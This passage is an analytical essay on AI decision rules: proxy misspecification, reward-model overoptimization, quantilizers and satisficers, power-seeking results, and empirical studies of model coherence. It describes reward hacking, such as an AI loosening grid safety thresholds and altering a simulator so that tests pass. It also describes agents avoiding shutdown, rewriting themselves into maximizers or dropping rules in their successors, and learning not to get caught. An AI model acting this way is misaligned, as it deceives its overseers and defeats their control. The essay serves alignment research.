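| Information needed, in millions of bits | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

Suppose that 95% of simple policies are harmless, like the robot's. An agent that picks one of them at random is safe 95% of the time, while a perfectly informed maximizer whose goal carries 4 million bits is safe at most half the time.

Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger than ten million bits, which is about a megabyte. In their example, an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If the goal is few outages and passing simulated safety tests, the system could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer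 could rule out this trick after noticing it, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this by sorting outcomes into kinds, where all outcomes of one kind are equally good. In that version, p is the probability that the agent can reach a given kind of outcome. The researchers argue that p may be just as low as before, but their argument relies on similar outcomes being attainable or unattainable together.

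That seems doubtful for broad kinds of outcomes. A very capable agent could almost always find some way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, for example. If the agent could reach each kind of outcome half the time, the 8.5 million bits in the example would fall to 17. The argument is therefore much weaker if designers can describe what people want in broad terms that still rule out the bad outcomes.

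The designer is also assumed to know nothing about which outcomes will be attainable. If the designer in the example knew which group it would be, 10 bits would be enough. Real designers know a good deal about the circumstances in which their systems will operate.

The goal must also depend only on outcomes, which excludes goals that judge the agent's actions directly, such as imitating people or following a rule. Finally, the designer has to fix the goal before the agent learns about the world. An agent that later asked questions or accepted corrections might need much less information at the start.

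### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with a poor proxy can do better than either extreme. Their agent starts from a default, which is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the true goal. It then weighs the expected proxy score against the KL divergence from that default, just as Ortega and Braun's commuter weighs utility against departing from a habit. A higher λ, like a higher β, brings the agent closer to a maximizer. "Goldilocks' law" states that some proxy and some λ above 0 will beat the default, however little information the designer can give about the true goal, provided only that some default policies may be better than others by that goal.

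In the proof, the proxy equals k times the true value plus random noise. The noise favors no particular policy, so a small step away from the default helps on average. At first, true value rises by k times the variance in true value among the default policies for each unit of λ. With two default policies worth 0 and 1, and k = 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.0025. The law guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny, and the designer still has to find the right λ.

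Marklund and colleagues describe this as limiting the agent's capabilities, but in their model the agent's predictor is still perfect and only the decision rule has changed. The outcome improves because the agent doesn't fully maximize, even though it knows just as much.

### The rise and fall of true scores

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model, a neural network that scores answers, as a stand-in. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers for the proxy score and checked the gold score.

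They measured optimization by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-N sampling, they used the formula

log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, later proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely and N isn't too large.

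Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. To illustrate the shape, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 24 million |
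|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, by the formula | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gain in gold score | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0 |

The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

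Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimizing against the proxy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. In this comparison, the more capable model was no quicker to exploit the proxy's flaws. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, though, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

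Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. Random error can't explain the fall, because if the true score is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher true score on average. That is why mediocre forecasts reduced the maximizer's gains in the example with 100 options but never reversed them.

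### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often try to prevent this by penalizing a model for diverging from its base model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose an agent behaves like its base model most of the time, but occasionally takes an action that the proxy overrates by at least t. Each row of this table raises the average proxy score by at least 10:

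| Error t | How often the agent exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail (probability 1/t²) | KL divergence, light tail (probability e⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, the agent can get the same proxy score while staying closer and closer to the base model, and its actions needn't be any more useful. A light tail prevents the agent from keeping the same score as it gets closer. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty for departing from the base model raises true value without limit.

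Kwa and colleagues show that the problem also arises without KL penalties. They consider an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy score is above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to that of a random option. A quantilizer with a very small q would lose its gains in the same way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which stronger optimization actively lowers true value.

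Capping the proxy score rules out these enormous errors, and they may be uncommon in practice anyway. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that scored extremely high on one of the models. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. But errors probably aren't independent of true value, and future reward models could have heavier tails.

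### Deciding how hard to optimize

If true results rise and then fall, designers can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate the best N. It relies on a theorem that true results change direction at most once as N grows. That can't hold for every proxy, because if proxy scores were misleading in the top 1% of answers but reliable again in the top 0.01%, results would rise, fall and rise again. Designers also need a way to get the true scores for the sample.

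Other researchers have changed the rule so that a large N does no harm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large, and proposes a method that is more cautious about answers for which the proxy may be wrong. On school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. But beyond a certain N, the new method also stopped raising the proxy score, so the extra computing was of little use.

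*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a different cautious method whose accuracy on the same kind of problem kept improving as N increased. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often the chosen answer beats another answer in a comparison. Best-of-N can still exploit the proxy by that standard, but they prove that a simple variant does not.

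No method can fully make up for a poor proxy. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are cases where it falls short of a better policy by at least

¼ × √C × (typical error of the proxy).

The typical error is the root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and C measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the base model. If the better policy draws evenly from the best 1% of the base model's answers, C is 100, and with a typical error of 0.02 the shortfall is at least 0.05. If it draws evenly from the best 0.01%, the same typical error gives a shortfall of at least 0.5.

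Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a given amount of preference data can take an agent. They treat the true values of answers as independent normal draws. An agent can choose well only among answers that someone has compared, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If all of these are relevant to the question, no procedure can gain more than

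√(2 log(1 + 2M))

standard deviations. This is essentially the earlier bound on the best of n draws, with the amount of data in place of the number of options. It gives 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons, 5.4 for a million and 6.5 for a billion. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons contained no errors, the square root of log M explained at least 97% of the variation in the best gold score each proxy could reach. So here too there is a limit on how well a maximizer can do, and designers can raise it only by providing more information about the goal.

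### Maximizing while unsure of the goal

A defender of maximizing can reply that these agents went wrong by trusting the proxy, not by maximizing. The proxy is only evidence about the true goal, so a sensible agent would use it to estimate the expected true value of each option, and maximize that.

Aouad and colleagues use a proxy of this kind in their proofs. If every score is the correct expected true value given the data, the agent's choice is worth its score on average, so pushing the score higher can't lower the average true result. The true result rises and then falls only when some attractive options have scores that are too high.

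Suppose an agent in the three-answer example knows that A is worth 0.9. It thinks C is worth 0.95 if its high score is genuine and 0.4 if the score is a fluke. If it thinks these are equally likely, C is worth 0.675 on average, so it chooses A. It would also see some value in asking a person about C first, because it could switch if C turned out to be good. But if it puts the chance of a fluke at only 5%, C is worth about 0.92 on average, so it chooses C and gets 0.4. It prefers A only if it puts the chance of a fluke above about 9%.

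The catastrophe theorem can still apply despite this reply. Marklund and colleagues show that replacing the proxy with the expected true value given that proxy never makes the agent worse off, but the same information requirement applies because the agent still judges outcomes without considering how it would reach them.

A maximizer that used everything it knew could do much better. Return to the million groups of outcomes, and suppose the designer has identified a safe outcome in 10% of them:

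| Agent | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the fixed proxy | 10% |
| Picks a simple policy blindly | 95% |
| Aims for an identified safe outcome if it can reach one, and otherwise picks a simple policy | 95.5% |

The last agent maximizes expected true value. It knows that simple policies are usually harmless, and it takes that into account when the proxy is uninformative. It could always pick a simple policy, so by Good's theorem its extra knowledge can't lower the value it expects. The catastrophe theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the agent uses what it knows about the world to revise its estimate of the goal.

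This reply explains much of the case for non-maximizing procedures. Holding back is worthwhile because the goal is uncertain, and a maximizer that represents that uncertainty correctly will hold back when it should. It can also do better than a fixed limit. In the three-answer example it gets 0.9, compared with 0.88 for the best quantilizer, and it can act more ambitiously as it learns what people want.

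But the reply doesn't remove the case, because the agent's probabilities have to be right for the options that a wide search turns up, which are often unlike any that people have judged. If the agent gives no probability to people caring about something, nothing in its goal will stop it from sacrificing that thing. A quantilizer's guarantee requires a base distribution that people can trust, but it doesn't require anyone to know what the goal leaves out. Which procedure is better depends on whether designers have more reason to trust the agent's uncertainty or the base distribution.

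Researchers could test this by collecting preferences from people told to ignore, say, whether an answer's sources exist, and giving the same data to a quantilizer and to a maximizer that is uncertain about its goal. People who did care about the sources would then judge the answers as both agents searched more widely. If the maximizer's results kept improving, there would be little reason to give it a fixed limit. If they rose and then fell, its uncertainty would not have covered the missing consideration. Researchers would need to repeat the test with more capable models, which might be better both at guessing what people had left out and at finding answers that exploit the omission.

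## Would a more intelligent non-maximizer stay one, and could it compete?

A limit on how hard an agent optimizes is useful only as long as the agent keeps it. So far we have mostly assumed that each agent's decision rule stays fixed while its predictor or search improves. But a very capable agent may be able to edit its own program or write one for another agent. It may also have to compete with agents that have no such limit.

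### A satisficer's easiest plan

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can improve itself is probably as dangerous as a maximizer. Suppose its target is an expected total of nine paperclips, which it meets once it's 90% sure it has made ten. It could work out a complicated plan for making them, or it could rewrite itself as an agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips and leave the planning to that agent. The maximizer can expect to make at least as many paperclips as the satisficer would, so if rewriting itself is easy, that is the simplest way for the satisficer to meet its target.

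Readers of the post objected that a satisficer already expecting to meet its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the target too, and that an agent always content to stay as it was would never get anything done.

One reader, BruceyB, found a case where the satisficer does have a reason to change. The satisficer, whose target is still nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it turns those down, it gets ten. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, so it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its target. A maximizer would turn down the nine, so it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the show starts.

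But the agent could also meet the target by choosing a complete plan in advance and sticking to it. The plan "turn down the nine" is worth 9, so the agent can adopt it and remain a satisficer. This is the resolute choice that kept free information from harming Wakker's agents. On the show, the agent would act just like a maximizer, but when several plans meet the target, it could still take any of them.

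Other readers thought Armstrong had described satisficing badly. They preferred an agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips, which has no reason to rewrite itself for the show. It would also turn down a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer would accept because the expected number is ten. Armstrong answered that an agent with capped utility is already a maximizer.

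Except in cases like the game show, the argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer. Whether it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. Armstrong wrote in 2015 that this was the real problem with satisficers. If one in 1,000 acceptable plans involves building a maximizer and the agent picks among them at random, it has a 0.1% chance of building one each time it chooses, but a 63% chance over 1,000 choices. Once a maximizer exists, the satisficer may be unable to stop it. An agent that always chose the acceptable plan with the fewest side effects might never build one.

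### Agents that would not become maximizers

A later post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, describes an agent that wants its expected utility to stay between two bounds. Such an agent generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, which might overshoot the upper bound, or into a minimizer, which might fall below the lower one.

Suppose an agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its utility is the number it picks. Always taking the higher number gives an average of 2/3, and picking at random gives 1/2. If the agent's average utility must fall between bounds just above and below 0.52, it could take the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. This policy averages 25/48, or about 0.52 (the post mistakenly gives 19/48). No natural utility function would lead a maximizer to behave this way.

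According to the post itself, the design isn't directly useful. The bounds also apply only to the average, so the agent could satisfy them by tossing a coin to decide whether to build a maximizer or a minimizer. The SatisfIA group rejected this way of achieving an average as far too dangerous.

Quantilizers have no special reason to build other quantilizers either. Suppose people would build a maximizer in one decision out of a million, and that doing so scores higher on the proxy than anything else they would do. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then builds one in one decision out of 10,000, so it has about a 10% chance of building at least one over 1,000 decisions. Taylor's guarantee still holds for each decision, because any harm the maximizer does counts as harm from the action of building it. But the guarantee helps only if people would build dangerous maximizers very rarely.

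### Losing money in a circle

A well-known argument holds that capable agents will end up as maximizers because other agents could exploit them if they weren't. Suppose an agent would rather go to Athens than Berlin, to Berlin than Cairo, and to Cairo than Athens. It has a ticket to Athens, and will pay $1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers:

| Ticket it holds | Ticket it takes instead | Total paid |
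|---|---|---|
| Athens | Cairo | $1 |
| Cairo | Berlin | $2 |
| Berlin | Athens | $3 |

The agent now has its original ticket but $3 less. A trader could repeat this until the agent runs out of money, so philosophers call the sequence a money pump.

These preferences violate transitivity, one of four conditions that, in Wakker's argument, together make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. If violating any of these conditions exposes an agent to a sure loss of money, and capable agents avoid sure losses, then capable agents will behave like maximizers.

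The argument doesn't work for continuity, the condition that rules out sudden jumps in preference. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of some disaster, and a penny to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller. That may be foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny.

Avoiding money pumps may also be less valuable than it sounds. A trader can run the ticket scheme only if it knows the agent's preferences and has the right tickets to sell. People usually exploit others by lying to them, threatening them or knowing more than they do, and a perfect maximizer is vulnerable to all of these. Many company boards decide by majority vote and their companies survive, even though majority voting can produce the same kind of circular preferences. If one member ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, another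 in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B, the board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by two votes to one.

An agent with circular preferences might not want to remove the cycle from its successors' preferences. If it prefers Cairo to Athens and builds a successor that prefers Athens to Cairo, the successor will pay to exchange a Cairo ticket for an Athens one, a trade the original agent would not want.

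The agent can also avoid the loss by remembering its past trades. When someone offers to sell it the Athens ticket back, it can refuse because buying the ticket would leave it where it started, with less money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar point about agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that they can't compare every pair of options. Suppose you can't say whether you would rather be a lawyer or a musician, and a $1,000 difference in the lawyer's salary wouldn't settle it. You might trade a law job for a place in an orchestra, and then trade that place for the same law job at $1,000 less. Each trade seems acceptable, but together they leave you worse off.

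Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. After joining the orchestra, you would refuse the lower-paid law job because you had turned down a better one. You would still have no overall ranking of the two careers. Someone who had turned down nothing could choose any of the three jobs, so following this rule doesn't amount to maximizing a fixed utility function over jobs. But the rule does narrow your options as you make more decisions.

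Even when the argument works, we can't infer from it what the agent will maximize. A utility function can reward behavior of any kind, including following a rule, as the example of the twitching creature showed. To predict that an agent will drop its rule, we also have to assume that it cares only about certain kinds of results.

### Keeping options open

Non-maximizers may also behave in some of the ways that make people worry about maximizers, such as avoiding being switched off, because an agent that is off can't achieve much. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that satisficers and some quantilizers, like maximizers, tend to keep their options open.

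Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can turn left and die, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, the second-best in two and the worst in two. The table shows how often four agents survive. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, and both quantilizers have q = 0.5.

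| | Death is best | Death is second | Death is worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Satisficer | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Quantilizer, all outcomes equally likely in the base distribution | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Quantilizer, death has a 90% chance in the base distribution | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The maximizer, the satisficer and the first quantilizer survive equally often on average because two of the three outcomes require survival. An agent that picked an outcome at random, or always picked the worst one, would also survive 67% of the time.

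Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable if changing its goal can change what it chooses in this way. They show that if n outcomes require survival for every one that doesn't, at least n times as many assignments of utility favor survival as favor death.

The result for quantilizers assumes that every outcome is equally likely in the base distribution, and the last row of the table shows how much this assumption matters. If an AI system drew its actions from those of people who nearly always let their operators switch things off, it would usually do the same, even if staying on would serve most goals better.

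More capable agents can be easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps. An early learning program called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could have led it to collect treasure elsewhere. A program that explores well can learn to reach many rooms, and most of the goals we could give it would then require leaving the first room.

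The theorem is based on counting possible goals, but designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove anyone will build an AI system that seeks power. They would not worry about a system that shared human interests or one whose decisions nobody could retarget. Still, the result means that replacing a maximizer with a satisficer isn't enough to make an agent indifferent to being switched off.

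### Pressure from inside and outside the agent

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers three arguments that a very capable AI system would end up caring only about the future state of the world, not about what it does along the way. If these arguments are right, an agent that follows rules for their own sake won't last.

One argument is that when an AI system thinks about its own preferences, its preferences about the future will lead it to remove the others. For example, suppose an assistant promotes its owner's health on weekdays and her enjoyment at weekends. On a Friday, it could improve her long-term health by deleting its weekend goal. But the assistant has a reason to do this because it pursues the two goals at different times. An agent that cared about health and about respecting its owner's choices at the same time would count deleting either concern as a loss.

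Byrnes thinks the argument is probably wrong or overstated, but is somewhat unsure. People who make it sometimes talk about "optimization pressure" as if it came from outside the AI system. Byrnes replies that the system will optimize what it wants to optimize, using methods it wants to use.

A reader of the essay puts the argument in terms of building successors. An AI system that wants there to be more human lives will build successors that want the same, but one that only objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on its objection. If a successor without the objection would be more useful, the system could build it without breaking its own rule. The reader adds that rewriting yourself is much like building a successor, so the system could also drop its own rules when it rewrites itself.

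Byrnes answers that some preferences concern the whole course of events and still carry over to successors. Suppose an AI system wants you to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock you up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and hand it to you later. If it instead wants you to keep power at every moment, it can't follow that plan, and it has a reason to build successors that won't follow it either. A rule is therefore more likely to last if the agent wants others to follow it too. The drawback is that such a preference gives the agent more reason to interfere with others, just as someone who wants nobody to lie may interfere more than someone who merely doesn't lie.

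Another of the three arguments is that developers keep the systems that earn the most reward in training, and those may be the ones that plan how to get it. Byrnes finds this "real and scary" for current reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards outward behavior. A system trained this way may learn not to get caught rather than not to do wrong. Byrnes thinks the human brain produces compassion with a different kind of reward, so a solution probably exists, but nobody has worked it out yet.

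The remaining argument is that systems that care only about the future will outcompete the rest. Byrnes doesn't find this convincing, mainly because he expects one AI system to end up in control. That system would need to care about the future enough to gain control, but it could care about other things too. The mathematician John von Neumann didn't care only about the future, yet Byrnes is confident that a million very fast, telepathic copies of him could stop any rival from ever appearing. This reply is much weaker if many AI systems compete for a long time.

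### Who survives in a market

Economists have studied a similar question about markets, where traders and firms that do badly lose their money. Lawrence Blume and David Easley analyzed it in 1992. In a simple example of their kind of model, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and traders bet on it repeatedly. Each trader bets all their wealth every round, split between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is. Traders then share the pool in proportion to how much they bet on the winning side.

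Suppose Ann correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, Bob believes it is 50%, and they start with equal wealth. Each heads multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, Ann has about 88% of the money, and after 500 rounds with 300 heads, she has more than 99.99%.

Carl, another trader, has very little money, knows the correct odds and maximizes his expected wealth. As long as the market price implies less than a 60% chance of heads, he bets everything on heads. He loses it all the first time the coin lands tails, so his chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6%. Dividing a stake in proportion to the odds is the best policy for long-run growth, even though dividing guesses that way was a mistake in Simon's experiment. Ann, who divides her stake this way, is still maximizing something, the expected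 logarithm of her wealth. But a trader who followed her method as a rule of thumb, without calculating any expected utility, would do exactly as well.

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied traders who also choose how much to save. If people can bet on every possible event, all traders are equally patient, and some technical conditions hold, the most accurate forecasters end up with nearly all the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. This can fail if some bets aren't available or the less accurate traders are more patient. All the traders in these later models are expected-utility maximizers, so the results show that better prediction is an advantage, but they don't compare maximizing with other rules.

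A profit maximizer may not survive even if it knows the odds perfectly. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, firms go bankrupt when they run out of cash. To maximize the expected value of its payments to shareholders, a firm should pay out any cash above a certain level, since shareholders prefer money now to money later. Suppose that level is $3 million, and each year the firm has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. Three losing years in a row will always bankrupt it, and such a run will eventually happen. A firm that starts with $3 million and never pays anything out has a 70% chance of surviving forever. Dutta and Radner concluded that eventually almost none of the surviving firms would be profit maximizers.

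Competition favors whatever helps an agent survive and grow, which may or may not be maximizing its goal. An agent with a fixed target could fall behind rivals that reinvest everything they earn, but an agent that keeps large reserves might outlast those rivals.

### Competing with a constraint

Constraints needn't make an agent much less competitive. Suppose a trading system finds the most profitable trade and makes it if it's legal, but otherwise does nothing. It loses only the profit from illegal trades. If this reduces its growth from 10% to 9.5% a year, it will be about 4% behind an unconstrained rival after ten years and 20% behind after 50. It could come out ahead if the rival gets caught. Chess programs, an extreme case, consider only legal moves and never try to distract or threaten their opponents, yet they play far better than any person.

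Buyers of AI systems also have reasons to prefer constrained ones. A company doesn't want an assistant that might delete its files or break the law to finish a task, and it may not trust the assistant's calculations even if it agrees with the assistant's goals. Developers who want repeat customers and expect governments to watch them have a reason to supply systems that behave predictably.

Training such a system can be harder. A trading firm sees its profits every day, but it may take years to learn that a court considers a trade illegal. One possible method is to train an unconstrained system, then train a second one to copy it except where the first breaks a rule. If both training runs need the same amount of computing, the total doubles, which is expensive but not prohibitive. This method doesn't help if the first system is already too dangerous to train.

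These advantages depend on customers, courts and governments being able to notice bad behavior and respond to it. They shrink if AI systems become much more capable than the people who oversee them, or if developers are racing and feel they can't accept any delay. A small handicap also matters more in a fast race. If two equally capable systems repeatedly improve themselves, one by 10% each time and the other by 9.5%, the second has 63% of the first one's capability after 100 improvements.

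### What researchers see in AI models

Two studies have measured whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, repeating each question with the options in both orders. Then they fitted a utility function to each model's answers. It gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that

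chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The more capable models were more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circles like the one with the three tickets, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed one, compared with the 25% we would expect if a model chose at random. The larger models also gave each gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results.

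But a satisficer can have perfectly consistent preferences and still take the first acceptable option. In another of the study's tests, which is closer to our question, the researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the option to which it gave the highest utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time, and smaller ones less often. This suggests some movement toward maximizing, though the models still often named something else.

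They also asked the models about future changes to their own preferences. Larger models responded less favorably to major changes, which might make a capable model more likely to keep whatever decision rule it has. The researchers note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist being changed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias² and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for heuristics. Steady pursuit of the wrong goal would show up as bias, and erratic behavior as variance. The researchers define incoherence as

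variance / (bias² + variance).

For example, a model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 has a total error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A better model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a total error of only 5, but an incoherence of 80%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their mistakes were. Harder tasks take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were much more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

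On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

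Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, so the training goal was probably not seriously wrong. If a goal leaves something out, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors disappear. Simply averaging several answers from o4-mini also cut its variance in proportion to the number of answers and left its bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging four answers from the better model would lower its incoherence from 80% to 50%.

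The studies don't contradict each other, because a model can have stable preferences when answering short questions and still act inconsistently during a long task. Neither study identifies the model's decision rule. A maximizer with unreliable forecasts would look incoherent, and so would a quantilizer working as designed, because it chooses at random. Both studies also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

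### What would settle the question

A more direct test would let agents change their own rules. Researchers could build satisficers, quantilizers and rule-followers from the same model, put them in a closed test environment, and ask each to write the program for its successor. Each successor would then write the next program. The researchers would check how each program makes decisions, and repeat the test with more capable models.

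The test should include some agents that can meet their targets without changing and others that can't, as in the game show. If Armstrong is right, satisficers in the second group should often switch to maximizing, and more capable ones should find the switch more easily. The test should also compare agents that choose complete plans with agents that decide one step at a time, and compare different ways of choosing among acceptable plans. For rule-followers, the important comparison is between a rule that covers only the agent's own actions and one that also covers its successors' actions.

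A rule has to survive nearly every change to last. If each new program has a 99% chance of keeping the rule, only 37% of agents will still have it after 100 generations, compared with 90% if the chance is 99.9%.

To test whether constrained agents can compete, researchers could give constrained and unconstrained agents equal computing power and let them trade for many rounds. They should vary how often agents get caught breaking rules and how quickly winners can reinvest. If the constrained agents keep a steady share of the wealth only when enforcement is strong, their survival depends on that enforcement as well as on their design.
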